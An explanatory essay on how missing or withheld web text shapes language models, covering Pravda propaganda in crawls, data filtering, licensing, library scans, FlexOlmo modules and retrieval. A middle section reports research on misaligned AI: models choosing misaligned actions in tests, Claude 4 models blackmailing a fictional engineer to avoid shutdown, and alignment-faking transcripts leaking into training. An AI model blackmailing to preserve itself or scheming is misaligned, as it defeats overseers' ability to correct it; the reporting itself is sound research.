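To test the two explanations, Alyukov and colleagues compared chatbots' answers to three types of question. Three questions were about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy. The other five came from NewsGuard. The researchers reasoned that if the network had influenced chatbots broadly, its sites should be cited in answers to all three types. None of the answers to the widely reported questions cited them. The questions about Pravda-only details produced 20 of the citations, and NewsGuard's produced 14.

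This is good evidence that the chatbots cited Pravda mainly when they had little else to cite, but weaker evidence against planting, because planted text would also have most effect where it has few competitors. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk and doesn't seem to pick neglected subjects. But text published in bulk will fill some data voids by accident, and the person asking gets the same answer whether or not the void was targeted. In *Talking points* (2025), Maristany de las Casas describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids. An article on Ridl, a site about Russian affairs, also considers the two sets of findings compatible.

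The second study is small, and Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations. Both studies tested chatbots that could search the web, so neither can show what the underlying models learned in training.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, looked at training text directly. It found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site has a sitemap, which helps crawlers find its pages. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl, they would make up only about one page in 50,000, but they could still outnumber all other pages on a neglected subject.

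To find out whether such pages reach a model, the group gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a known article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The model's training text ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the test can't show whether newer models have learned from the network. DFRLab's claim that the pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers goes further than this evidence.

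### What can offset the tilt

Developers can make up for some refusals by paying for the missing text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of other companies. The researchers attribute this difference to licensing deals. OpenAI's news text may therefore be less skewed than that of a small developer who relies on Common Crawl.

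Developers can also remove unreliable sites. If the developer in the earlier example dropped the 627 remaining misinformation sites, the misinformation share would be zero, however many newspapers had refused. Large developers probably do some filtering like this, but they rarely publish which sources they remove or how much weight they give the rest, so outsiders can't calculate the final mixture. The RT article shows that Meta's filters let at least some propaganda through.

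*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a Latvian company filtered the training text for its model, which covers 34 European languages. The company removed sites that spread disinformation, including the Pravda network and Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. The remaining Russian text still contained a great deal of propaganda, so the company sorted that text into 200 groups by subject and deleted the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

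Bergmanis and colleagues justified their stricter treatment of Russian by noting that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison. Most Russian-language text comes from Russia, so what remains online overrepresents the state's view. This is also coverage bias, but caused by censorship rather than refusal. However, a filter that deletes whole subjects also deletes Russian writing that criticises the war, leaving a gap in the Russian data on those subjects. They acknowledge that they may have lost public discussion from forums. They didn't test the finished model for political bias, so it isn't known how well the filter worked.

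Weighting is less drastic. To bring the misinformation share back from 31% to 17%, the developer could show the model each remaining reputable site about 2.2 times as often. That much repetition is practical, since TildeOpen's developers repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times. Meng likewise recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than they would get from their size alone.

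However, weighting corrects only for traits the developer measures. The Facebook survey adjusted its results for age and gender but not education, and people without a university degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. A second large survey, by the US Census Bureau, did adjust for education and race, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Giving extra weight to news sites that still allow crawlers could restore the balance between reliable and unreliable sources, but a local investigation that appeared only in a newspaper that refused would still be missing.

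## Do the gaps change a model's values?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding or removing the text of a community that avoids crawlers changes a model's values, meaning the opinions, priorities and norms its answers express. The evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of text, and most of them used far more text than a small community could supply.

A model can lack a community's values even when its training data includes the relevant facts. Suppose most members of the harmonium forum believe that a later restorer should be able to undo every repair. A model trained without the forum could correctly describe the properties of every glue on the market and still recommend the strongest, because its training text contains few arguments for a weaker one.

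### Partisan text and political opinions

In 2023 Shangbin Feng and colleagues took two small, already trained language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained separate copies further on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right. They then gave each copy a political questionnaire. The answers generally moved towards the politics of the added text, but most of the shifts were small. As content filters, the copies trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hate speech against minorities, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at recognising it against men and white people.

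*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits the filters that developers apply to training text. One annotator objected that deleting a passage would mean "loss of some political points of view", and the paper cites that experiment by Feng's team to predict that models would then be unable to represent those views. But Feng's team added text rather than removing it, and the models it used are tiny by current standards.

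*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the politics of training text with the politics of the finished models. Its sample comes from the training sets of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. About 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, and 1.7 to 2.6 times as many leaned left as leaned right.

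They then scored the text on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare:

stance of the text = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

If 600 documents support more social welfare and 200 oppose it, the score is (600 − 200) ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.5. To score the models on a similar scale, the team used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One statement was about making childcare free for at least three days a week. Each model responded to each statement 2,160 times, in varied wordings, because phrasing can change a model's answer.

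The scores of the text and the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is high, but each correlation is based on only eight points, one for each issue. The four pretraining corpora also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that they found an association but haven't shown that changing the text would change the answers.

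The resemblance between the corpora suggests that one small community's refusal to be crawled would make little difference to a model's politics. Different teams collected and filtered the corpora in different ways, yet the corpora leaned the same way on all eight issues. In OLMo 3's main corpus, about 3,840 of every 100,000 documents lean left and 2,170 lean right. Suppose a community supplied 100 of those 100,000 documents, about seven times the share that everything on the Gemini protocol might have, and all 100 leaned left. If it withdrew, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall from 1.77 to 1.72. Refusals by thousands of news sites remove much more political text, but nobody has traced the effect on a model's opinions.

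### A model trained on 4chan

4chan is an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Developers usually try to filter out such text, so 4chan is more a community they exclude than one that avoids crawlers. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of including it. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on C4, the filtered web corpus, and added enough 4chan posts to make up from 0% to 25% of the text, in steps of 5 percentage points. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so any difference between the versions came from the added posts.

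They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' responses to one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
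| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model that had never seen the forum, but after every kind of correction it was less toxic. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. Strong steering also made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, though weak steering hardly did.

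Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. Roughly speaking, each concept is a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, and there are more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions lie close together. They measure this closeness as follows:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the two directions, each with length 1. If toxicity and slang lie 30 degrees apart, their dot product is 0.87, and pushing the model one step away from toxicity also pushes it 0.87 of a step away from slang. In a toy model, a rare pattern became less entangled with others as more examples of it were added. The 4chan model likewise had a slightly clearer internal representation of toxicity, so steering could suppress toxicity with less damage to everything else.

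*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested small models trained on a deliberately small corpus, in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias, while removing the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce it as much. These measurements come from pretraining, before any correction, and Li and colleagues also found that toxic text made a model worse at that stage. The BabyLM study did not measure what happens after correction, so it does not contradict their results.

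The 4chan result shows that leaving out a community can make a model harder to correct, even if the developer wants to suppress that community's views. It is much less informative about a small forum, because one token in ten came from 4chan and the trait was toxicity, which is easy to score and which most developers already try to control. Li and colleagues leave open whether other traits behave the same way. If other traits do, a model trained on very little text about reversible repair might confuse the idea with general carefulness, and an instruction to respect it would work less well.

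### Whose views and claims do models express?

Opinion surveys show more directly whose values models share. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues asked several language models questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The typical mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models reflected the opinions of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the mismatch.

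Esin Durmus and colleagues ran a similar study that year using international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the answer closer to the views of that language's speakers.

These surveys can't show why a group is poorly represented. Older people may write less online, filters may remove more of what they write, or tuning may push the model towards other people's opinions. Pollsters don't sample people by whether they use Gopher or belong to a private Discord server, so the surveys have no category for most communities that stay out of web crawls.

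A newer study looks at the range of claims that models make about the world. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including events and public figures from 12 countries. They split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and measured the variety with a formula that ecologists use for counting species:

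diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, it scores 1.8.

The diversity of claims in models' answers has risen in most model families since 2022, contrary to a common fear that models are narrowing what people read. However, the top 40 Google results for a topic were still more diverse than any model's answers, with an average diversity of 3,110 compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the most common version.

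For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with the English Wikipedia article and the one in the local language. The claims matched the English article significantly better for five countries and the local article significantly better for none. Wikipedia is open in every language, so nobody was withholding the local text. A community's text can therefore be in the crawl and still have little influence on what a model writes.

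The requests were in English, which probably favoured English sources, and the study measured claims rather than opinions. It also excluded topics without a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article. That rules out most subjects on which a small community might be the main authority, so the study probably understates how narrow models are on those subjects.

### Does later tuning override the training text?

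Gaps in the pretraining text would hardly matter if tuning replaced the values a model had picked up from it. Santurkar's team found evidence that tuning changes a great deal. Models that had only been pretrained gave answers closest to those of moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Catholic Americans, while the answers of models tuned on human feedback shifted towards those of liberal, well-educated, wealthier and non-religious Americans.

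For OLMo 3, though, Ceron and colleagues found the same political direction before and after tuning. The tuning text leaned further left than the pretraining text, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Tuning may therefore have strengthened a lean the model already had.

The most controlled experiments concern a different set of values, those that guide how an AI system behaves when it could deceive people or resist being shut down. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers intend and misaligned if it pursues something else. Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes misaligned systems, and a model might learn from it that AI assistants behave this way.

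Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the total. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lectures, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of these documents AIs behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios:

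| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the first model's 45% is closer to no preference than to a consistent tendency to scheme. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain by chance, and it carried over to scenarios that none of the invented documents covered.

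The difference remained after all four models went through the same tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with misaligned examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. As with 4chan, training on examples of bad behaviour seems to have made that behaviour easier to correct.

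Other tests of the same idea have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the effect in a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on about 230,000 of Tice's aligned documents, another on as many of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They still differed in the expected order on Tice's own questions, though by less. The choice of documents made no consistent difference in realistic conversations or in tasks where the model acted on its own. On one test of concern for people's wellbeing, the copy trained on misaligned documents did better than the copy trained on aligned ones.

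Anthropic got a more lasting effect with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

They concluded that the safety tuning had covered conversations but not tasks in which the model used tools, so in those tasks the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. Adding documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through further training.

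These findings are hard to reconcile. If pretraining matters most where safety tuning is absent, the documents should have had a large effect on OpenAI's copies, which had no safety tuning. One possible reason is that Tice's documents describe what an AI did in a particular scenario, while Anthropic's explain principles and character. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues found that tuning on examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Nobody has compared the two kinds of document under the same conditions.

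If Anthropic's explanation is right, a small community's absence should matter least on subjects developers tune for, such as politics and dangerous requests. It should matter more on questions that tuning rarely touches, such as whether a repair ought to be reversible or how fan-fiction writers should warn their readers. Forum arguments about such questions also tend to give reasons, which may be the most influential kind of text. These predictions are an extrapolation, since all these experiments used large numbers of documents written for the purpose.

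Tuning can also give a model a community's outlook without all of the community's knowledge. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025), researchers aligned models with particular communities, then deleted some of the models' factual knowledge. The models still took those communities' characteristic stances. A developer could therefore teach a model the forum's attitude to repairs without having every thread, but would still need some source for that attitude.

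### Text withheld for the model's sake

Most communities that stay out of crawls do so to protect their members or their work. Some AI safety researchers want to keep text away from models because of what the models might learn from it.

Their main tool is the canary string, a long random identifier that an author places in a document. A developer can search the collected text for the string and drop every document that contains it. The method became well known through BIG-Bench, a large set of tests for language models, whose creators wanted to keep the answers out of training text. If a model can recite the string, that is evidence that some marked material got into its training text.

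Unlike a rule in robots.txt, the string stays with a document when somebody copies the full text to another site. It doesn't cover summaries or discussions, which usually leave it out, and it works only if developers choose to look for it. Some bloggers have used it anyway. *Misusing the BIG-Bench canary string* (2024) recommends a proposal to put the BIG-Bench string on personal blogs as a general request not to train on them, on the grounds that AI companies are more likely to respect it than other opt-outs.

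Anthropic had a practical reason to adopt canaries. Its researchers had run an experiment in which a model believed that a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods, was influencing its training. They published about 150,000 transcripts, which ended up in the pretraining text of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if it were real, or claimed to have instructions to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. This happened mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' distinctive format or covered similar subjects.

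Anthropic trained most of this behaviour away, and now adds canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. After some small experiments, it judged that the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more broadly. This is probably the closest real case to a small community's text entering a large model. A distinctive body of writing changed what the model said in narrow circumstances, apparently without changing its general values.

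Researchers withhold such text for two separate reasons. They want to keep models from knowing how people test and monitor them, and they fear that predictions of misbehaviour will come true because models learn from them. Alexander Turner's 2025 essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* set out the second concern and called for experiments. Turner later told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

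The forums where these researchers write would be the obvious place to start withholding material. *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* lists LessWrong and the Alignment Forum among these forums, and notes that neither blocked AI crawlers in its robots.txt at the time. It considers blocking whole sites or letting authors block single posts, but adds that it might be a shame for AIs to know none of the content. Several people who replied to Turner's essay made the stronger objection that a model meant to help align other models needs to know how alignment can fail.

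The experiments by Tice and colleagues give little support to the idea that withholding text improves a model's values. Their filter reduced misaligned choices, but it removed nearly all discussion of AI, including fiction. A few forums hold only a small part of that discussion, and if they withdrew, films and novels about murderous computers would make up a larger share of what remained. Adding aligned examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Many of the useful documents described an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it, so a filter for anything that mentions misbehaviour could remove helpful text.

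Adding text also has risks. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a very capable model might recognise invented stories about good AIs as an attempt to shape it, and come to distrust its developers. No experiment described here used a model capable enough to settle this.

Turner recommends changing how developers train models and leaving human conversation alone, and doubts that self-censorship could remove enough text to matter among trillions of tokens. That scale is also a problem for people who hope to influence models by publishing. Gwern argues in *Writing online* that people who don't write online are erasing their values and preferences from future models, and Gwern would pay to have all of Gwern.net included in training text. One person's essays are unlikely to change a model's general outlook, but they could well change how it answers on a subject that hardly anyone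 else has written about. A small forum that stays out of crawls also loses the most influence on such subjects.

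## How could missing knowledge be supplied?

A community that keeps its text out of web crawls can still let models use it. It can sell a licence, train part of a model itself, or let chatbots read its pages when somebody asks a question. Developers can also look for the same knowledge in libraries or ask people to write it down again. These approaches provide different text and leave the community with very different amounts of control.

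### Licences

News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a five-year, $250 million licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta made deals with seven publishers in December 2025, including CNN and Fox News, and has since signed one with Condé Nast. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* that Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million a year, while OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the Times of India may be worth about $5 million a year.

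*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the number of content deals at about 280 in April 2026. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive, had logged 99 by September, probably because the two counts include different kinds of content. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly estimates that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in 40% to 50% of deals. Including training and emphasizing it are different measures, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. Still, more of the money now pays for using articles in answers, which adds no lasting knowledge to the model.

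Licences work best for paywalled text, because a publisher owns it and already wants to sell it. The publisher can set an end date for the licence, but a model trained before that date keeps what it learned. The writers may have little say, though some at least get a share of the money. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists Le Monde as the first publisher to share AI revenue directly with its journalists, who get 25%.

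### Text with thousands of owners

Mumsnet, a British parenting forum, tried to sell its text to OpenAI. WIRED's *OpenAI Messed With the Wrong Mega-Popular Parenting Forum* reports that Mumsnet was told early on that datasets of more than a billion words were of interest. Mumsnet had six billion, but OpenAI later said that was too small and turned it down. Six billion English words are about 8 billion tokens, four times the generous estimate for everything on the Gemini protocol. A small forum is therefore unlikely to get an offer based on its size.

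A forum may also have no right to sell its members' posts. Members usually own the copyright in what they write, and the forum's terms determine what the host may do with it. Reddit's terms give it broad rights over users' posts, which allowed it to sign the licensing contracts it disclosed in 2024, worth $203 million in total. But *PETLP* (2025) quotes Reddit terms that forbid developers who use its data feed from training models on users' posts without the rights holders' permission.

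Suppose the harmonium forum's terms, written in 2012, allow it only to display posts. To sell them for training, it would have to ask the authors. If each author had a 70% chance of being reachable and willing, the forum could sell only about 6% of eight-person threads in full (0.7^8). It could sell the others with posts missing, but a missing post might be the one that corrects a mistake.

Buying data from the fediverse is even harder because no central body can sign an agreement for its roughly 13,600 servers, which have an average of about 765 accounts each. An administrator who sold a server's database would also be selling copies of posts by people on other servers, who never agreed to that administrator's terms.

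A collective can at least save small publishers from negotiating licenses themselves. The Internet Licensing Collective launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, publishers and platforms (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*). Its first customer, Yahoo, pays one fee for the whole collection, and the collective divides the money according to how Yahoo's AI search engine uses each publisher's content. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the fee is tied to revenue, but the collective's co-founder would not disclose the amount. The harmonium forum would still need its members' permission to join.

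### Payment per crawl

Cloudflare has tried a system that needs no negotiation. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The site owner sets one price per page for the whole site. The owner can still let chosen crawlers in free or block them.
2. A crawler asks for a page. Cloudflare answers with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", and the price.
3. If the crawler's operator is willing to pay, the crawler asks again and states that it accepts the price. It can also name the most it will pay in its first request.
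4. Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the operator and passes the money to the owner.

The crawler has to sign its requests cryptographically so that another program can't run up charges in its name. If its operator has no Cloudflare account, a demand for payment has the same effect as a block.

The payments could be very small. If the harmonium forum had 5,000 threads and charged one cent for each, a complete crawl would earn it $50, or 2.5 cents per person if divided among 2,000 authors. A crawler may need to collect a thread only once, however many people later benefit from it.

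A year after the launch, Conroy's post *Making AI search smarter* on Cloudflare's own blog called crawling "a crude measure of value" and announced experiments with payment per use. In one, the search company Ceramic.ai would pay publishers when their pages appear in its results. Payment per use suits retrieval because a company can record which pages it showed. With training, though, nobody can easily tell which of trillions of tokens shaped an answer, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that this makes it difficult to pay authors for each use, as music services do.

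### Library scans and open scholarship

Libraries hold a great deal of text that needs no license because its copyright has expired. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 volumes from Harvard's library, which Google had scanned in a project that began in 2006. The volumes contain 242 billion tokens, about 1.6% as many as were used to train Llama 3.

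About 60% of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920. English accounts for 44% of the tokens, German for 17% and French for 14%. Software found passages in 379 languages, but only 105 had more than 10 million tokens. Literature, law, religion and science make up most of the collection, which also includes about 14,000 volumes on music.

The harmonium was at its most popular in those years, so some of these books may well explain how its makers built the bellows. They can't include how a modern glue has held up since 1990. Old books can fill gaps in history and craft, but they also contain the attitudes of their time. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn of racist and colonial language.

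Newspapers from the same period are another source. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* describes a collection of 1.47 million scanned pages from Massachusetts, dated 1795 to 1930. Older software often turned the dense columns into gibberish. The new process separates each page into articles, notices and advertisements before reading them, and it produced over 16 billion tokens. Boston Public Library, which made the dataset with Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, says other libraries can run the same software on an ordinary workstation.

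Scanning is the slow part. WBHM's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive* reports that library staff take about an hour to scan 300 to 400 pages of fragile documents by hand. At that rate, Harvard's 394 million pages would have taken about 1 to 1.3 million hours.

Libraries can attach conditions to what they release. At launch, Harvard's licence allowed only noncommercial use and required users to give contact details. HathiTrust, a shared library of 19 million scanned volumes, is going further by preparing access to books still in copyright. Cohen (2026) reports in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* that HathiTrust has $5 million over five years for the project, which is restricted to noncommercial purposes. University researchers could train specialised models on those books, but the best-known chatbots would not benefit.

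Openly licensed scholarship is more useful for recent knowledge. Many research funders now require authors to publish under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse a paper if they credit its source, though most older literature has no such licence. If the acoustics paper on cracked harmonium reeds had one, a developer could add the paper to the training data, including its temperatures and failed alloys, without paying the journal.

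### Writing new text with a community

Some knowledge is in no archive because people have never written it down or have written it only in private chats. Developers can ask the people who have it. Aya, a 2023 project by the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, collected text this way in languages that AI companies had neglected.

The lab recruited volunteers through its online research community, and coordinators for individual languages found more speakers. Volunteers signed in to a website, chose their languages, and wrote questions or instructions with good answers. They also corrected existing examples and rated one another's work. The lab filtered the results and released them in February 2024 as 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, from 2,997 people in 119 countries. About 139,000 of the pairs were new, and the rest were edited versions of existing ones.

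That is about 68 pairs per person. The collection is useful for tuning a model but far too small to replace a pretraining corpus. The volunteers also chose their own subjects, so any gap that none of them thought of would remain. A project limited to one narrow subject could do better on that subject. If twenty harmonium repairers each described 50 repairs and how they had held up after five years, the resulting 1,000 accounts might contain most of what a model lacks on the subject.

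Aya used an open licence, so any company can train on the text, even for profit. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, refused to release its recordings on those terms. Mozilla, whose Common Voice project asks volunteers to record speech and check one another's recordings, has since opened a platform where communities can set their own terms for the data they contribute.

### Training a module without handing over the text

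*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives archives a different kind of control, letting them contribute without giving anyone their text. The researchers work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which a token picks up information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. FlexOlmo gives each data owner its own feed-forward parts, together called a module:

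1. The institute trains a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. The owner duplicates the feed-forward parts and trains the duplicate on its own text, using its own computers. The rest of the model stays fixed, including the original feed-forward parts, which run alongside the duplicate. Because every owner trains against the same fixed original, the separate modules work together later.
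3. The owner also makes a vector, a list of numbers that represents what its text is about. It starts from the average of vectors for sample documents and adjusts the result during training.
4. The owner sends the institute the module and the vector but keeps the text.
5. The institute combines the modules into one model. At each layer, a component called the router compares the current token with every owner's vector and uses the modules that match best. The full version uses four at a time.
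6. If an owner withdraws, the institute deletes that module and its vector. The model needs no retraining.

The router mixes the chosen modules in proportion to how well they match:

output = the sum, over the chosen modules, of wᵢ × Mᵢ(x)

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ · x) ÷ the sum of exp(rⱼ · x) over the chosen modules

Here x is the token, rᵢ is an owner's vector and Mᵢ(x) is the output of that owner's module. Suppose the harmonium forum's module scores 2 for the word "bellows" and the public module scores 1. The forum's module then gets a weight of 2.72² ÷ (2.72² + 2.72), or 73%, and the public module gets 27%.

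Shi and colleagues added seven modules to the public model, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit:

| Test | Public text only | With seven modules |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Coding | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |

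The average rose by 10 points, or 24%, though the paper's abstract reports an improvement of 41%. About half of the rise came from mathematics and coding, where the public model did very poorly. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed.

In a smaller test with three modules, FlexOlmo, which keeps the text separate, scored 47.8. A model trained on all the text together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

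The "closed" text was mostly a stand-in. The news and creative writing came from Common Crawl, so the experiment shows that separate training works, but not what a really closed archive would add. Each module also trained on 50 billion tokens, about 25 times the generous estimate for all the text on the Gemini protocol. At the speed the institute trained its public model, that would take at least 1,800 hours on a single high-end AI chip, or about $4,600 at $2.50 an hour. A university library could afford that. A hobby forum might raise the money, but it would still need someone able to do the training, and it has far too little text for a run of that size without repetition.

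### What a module can give away

A module can reveal some of the text it was trained on. To measure this, Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and had it generate the next 256 tokens ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original.

Extraction recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the mathematics module, and 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the mathematics text. The public model, which was not trained on that text, produced matches for 0.1%, because some openings have a predictable continuation. So about 60 of the 10,000 documents were extracted because of the module.

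A small archive might leak far more. To check that their method worked, the researchers trained a model for 100 passes over a small dataset and then extracted 60% of it. A forum that repeated its few million tokens to fill a long training run would come closer to those conditions. For private or sensitive text, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any single document. This would protect members better but make the module less likely to learn a fact that only one post contains.

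Deleting a module removes its influence only from the model that the institute runs. If the institute has published the module, as it did with those in this experiment, other people can keep their copies. A community that wants to be able to withdraw needs both the technique and an agreement about who may hold the module.

### Reading a page when somebody asks

Retrieval lets a model answer with facts it didn't learn in training. When somebody asks about leaking bellows, the chatbot sends queries to a search index, takes passages from the best results and adds them to the model's input along with the question. It may also fetch a whole page from the forum's server. The model then writes an answer from this text. Its parameters don't change, so the chatbot has to look the page up again next time.

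Fetching live pages suits rare knowledge, because one good page can be enough. It also leaves the forum in control of the text. If a member corrects a thread today, an answer tomorrow can include the correction. If the forum deletes the thread, chatbots that fetch the live page can no longer read it.

The chatbot has to find the page first, and many site owners who object to training also block search crawlers. Some do this accidentally when they copy a long list of AI crawlers into robots.txt without separating those that collect training data from those that build search indexes. Search engines also share results, so blocking one crawler can unexpectedly remove a site from other search engines. Fox warns that a site that blocks Googlebot also disappears from Brave's search engine, which Claude uses.

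Others deliberately block search crawlers. Overloaded libraries block any bot that strains their servers, and publishers have less reason to admit search crawlers now that AI answers send them fewer readers. Conroy cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study, which found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary, about half the rate for searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1%.

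The shared opt-out signal should make it easier to refuse training while allowing search, but it won't settle what happens when a chatbot opens a page at a user's request. Fox found that most of these user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt. The companies argue that such a program acts for a person, as a browser does, and browsers have never checked the file. An owner who disagrees has to configure the server to block the fetcher by name, which many people on hosted sites can't do. Retrieval therefore supplies some text that its owners have tried to withhold.

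Retrieval also affects an answer only when the chatbot searches. If a user asks which glue to buy and the model answers without searching, the forum members' belief in reversible repairs doesn't affect the answer, even if the forum's pages are open.

### Rewriting existing text

Developers also train models on synthetic text, which another model has written. An Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) describes it as lower in quality than human writing. But even excellent synthetic text can't supply an arbitrary fact that is missing from its sources.

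Suppose a harmonium factory used either hide glue or casein, and nothing that the writing model has ever seen depends on which. The model would then produce the same text, with the same probabilities, whichever glue the factory had used. Reading a million pages of that text couldn't tell anyone the answer. In information theory this is called the data processing inequality:

information about the fact in the rewritten text ≤ information about the fact in the sources

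A model can learn new things by running a program or an experiment, but neither would reveal what a factory did in 1890.

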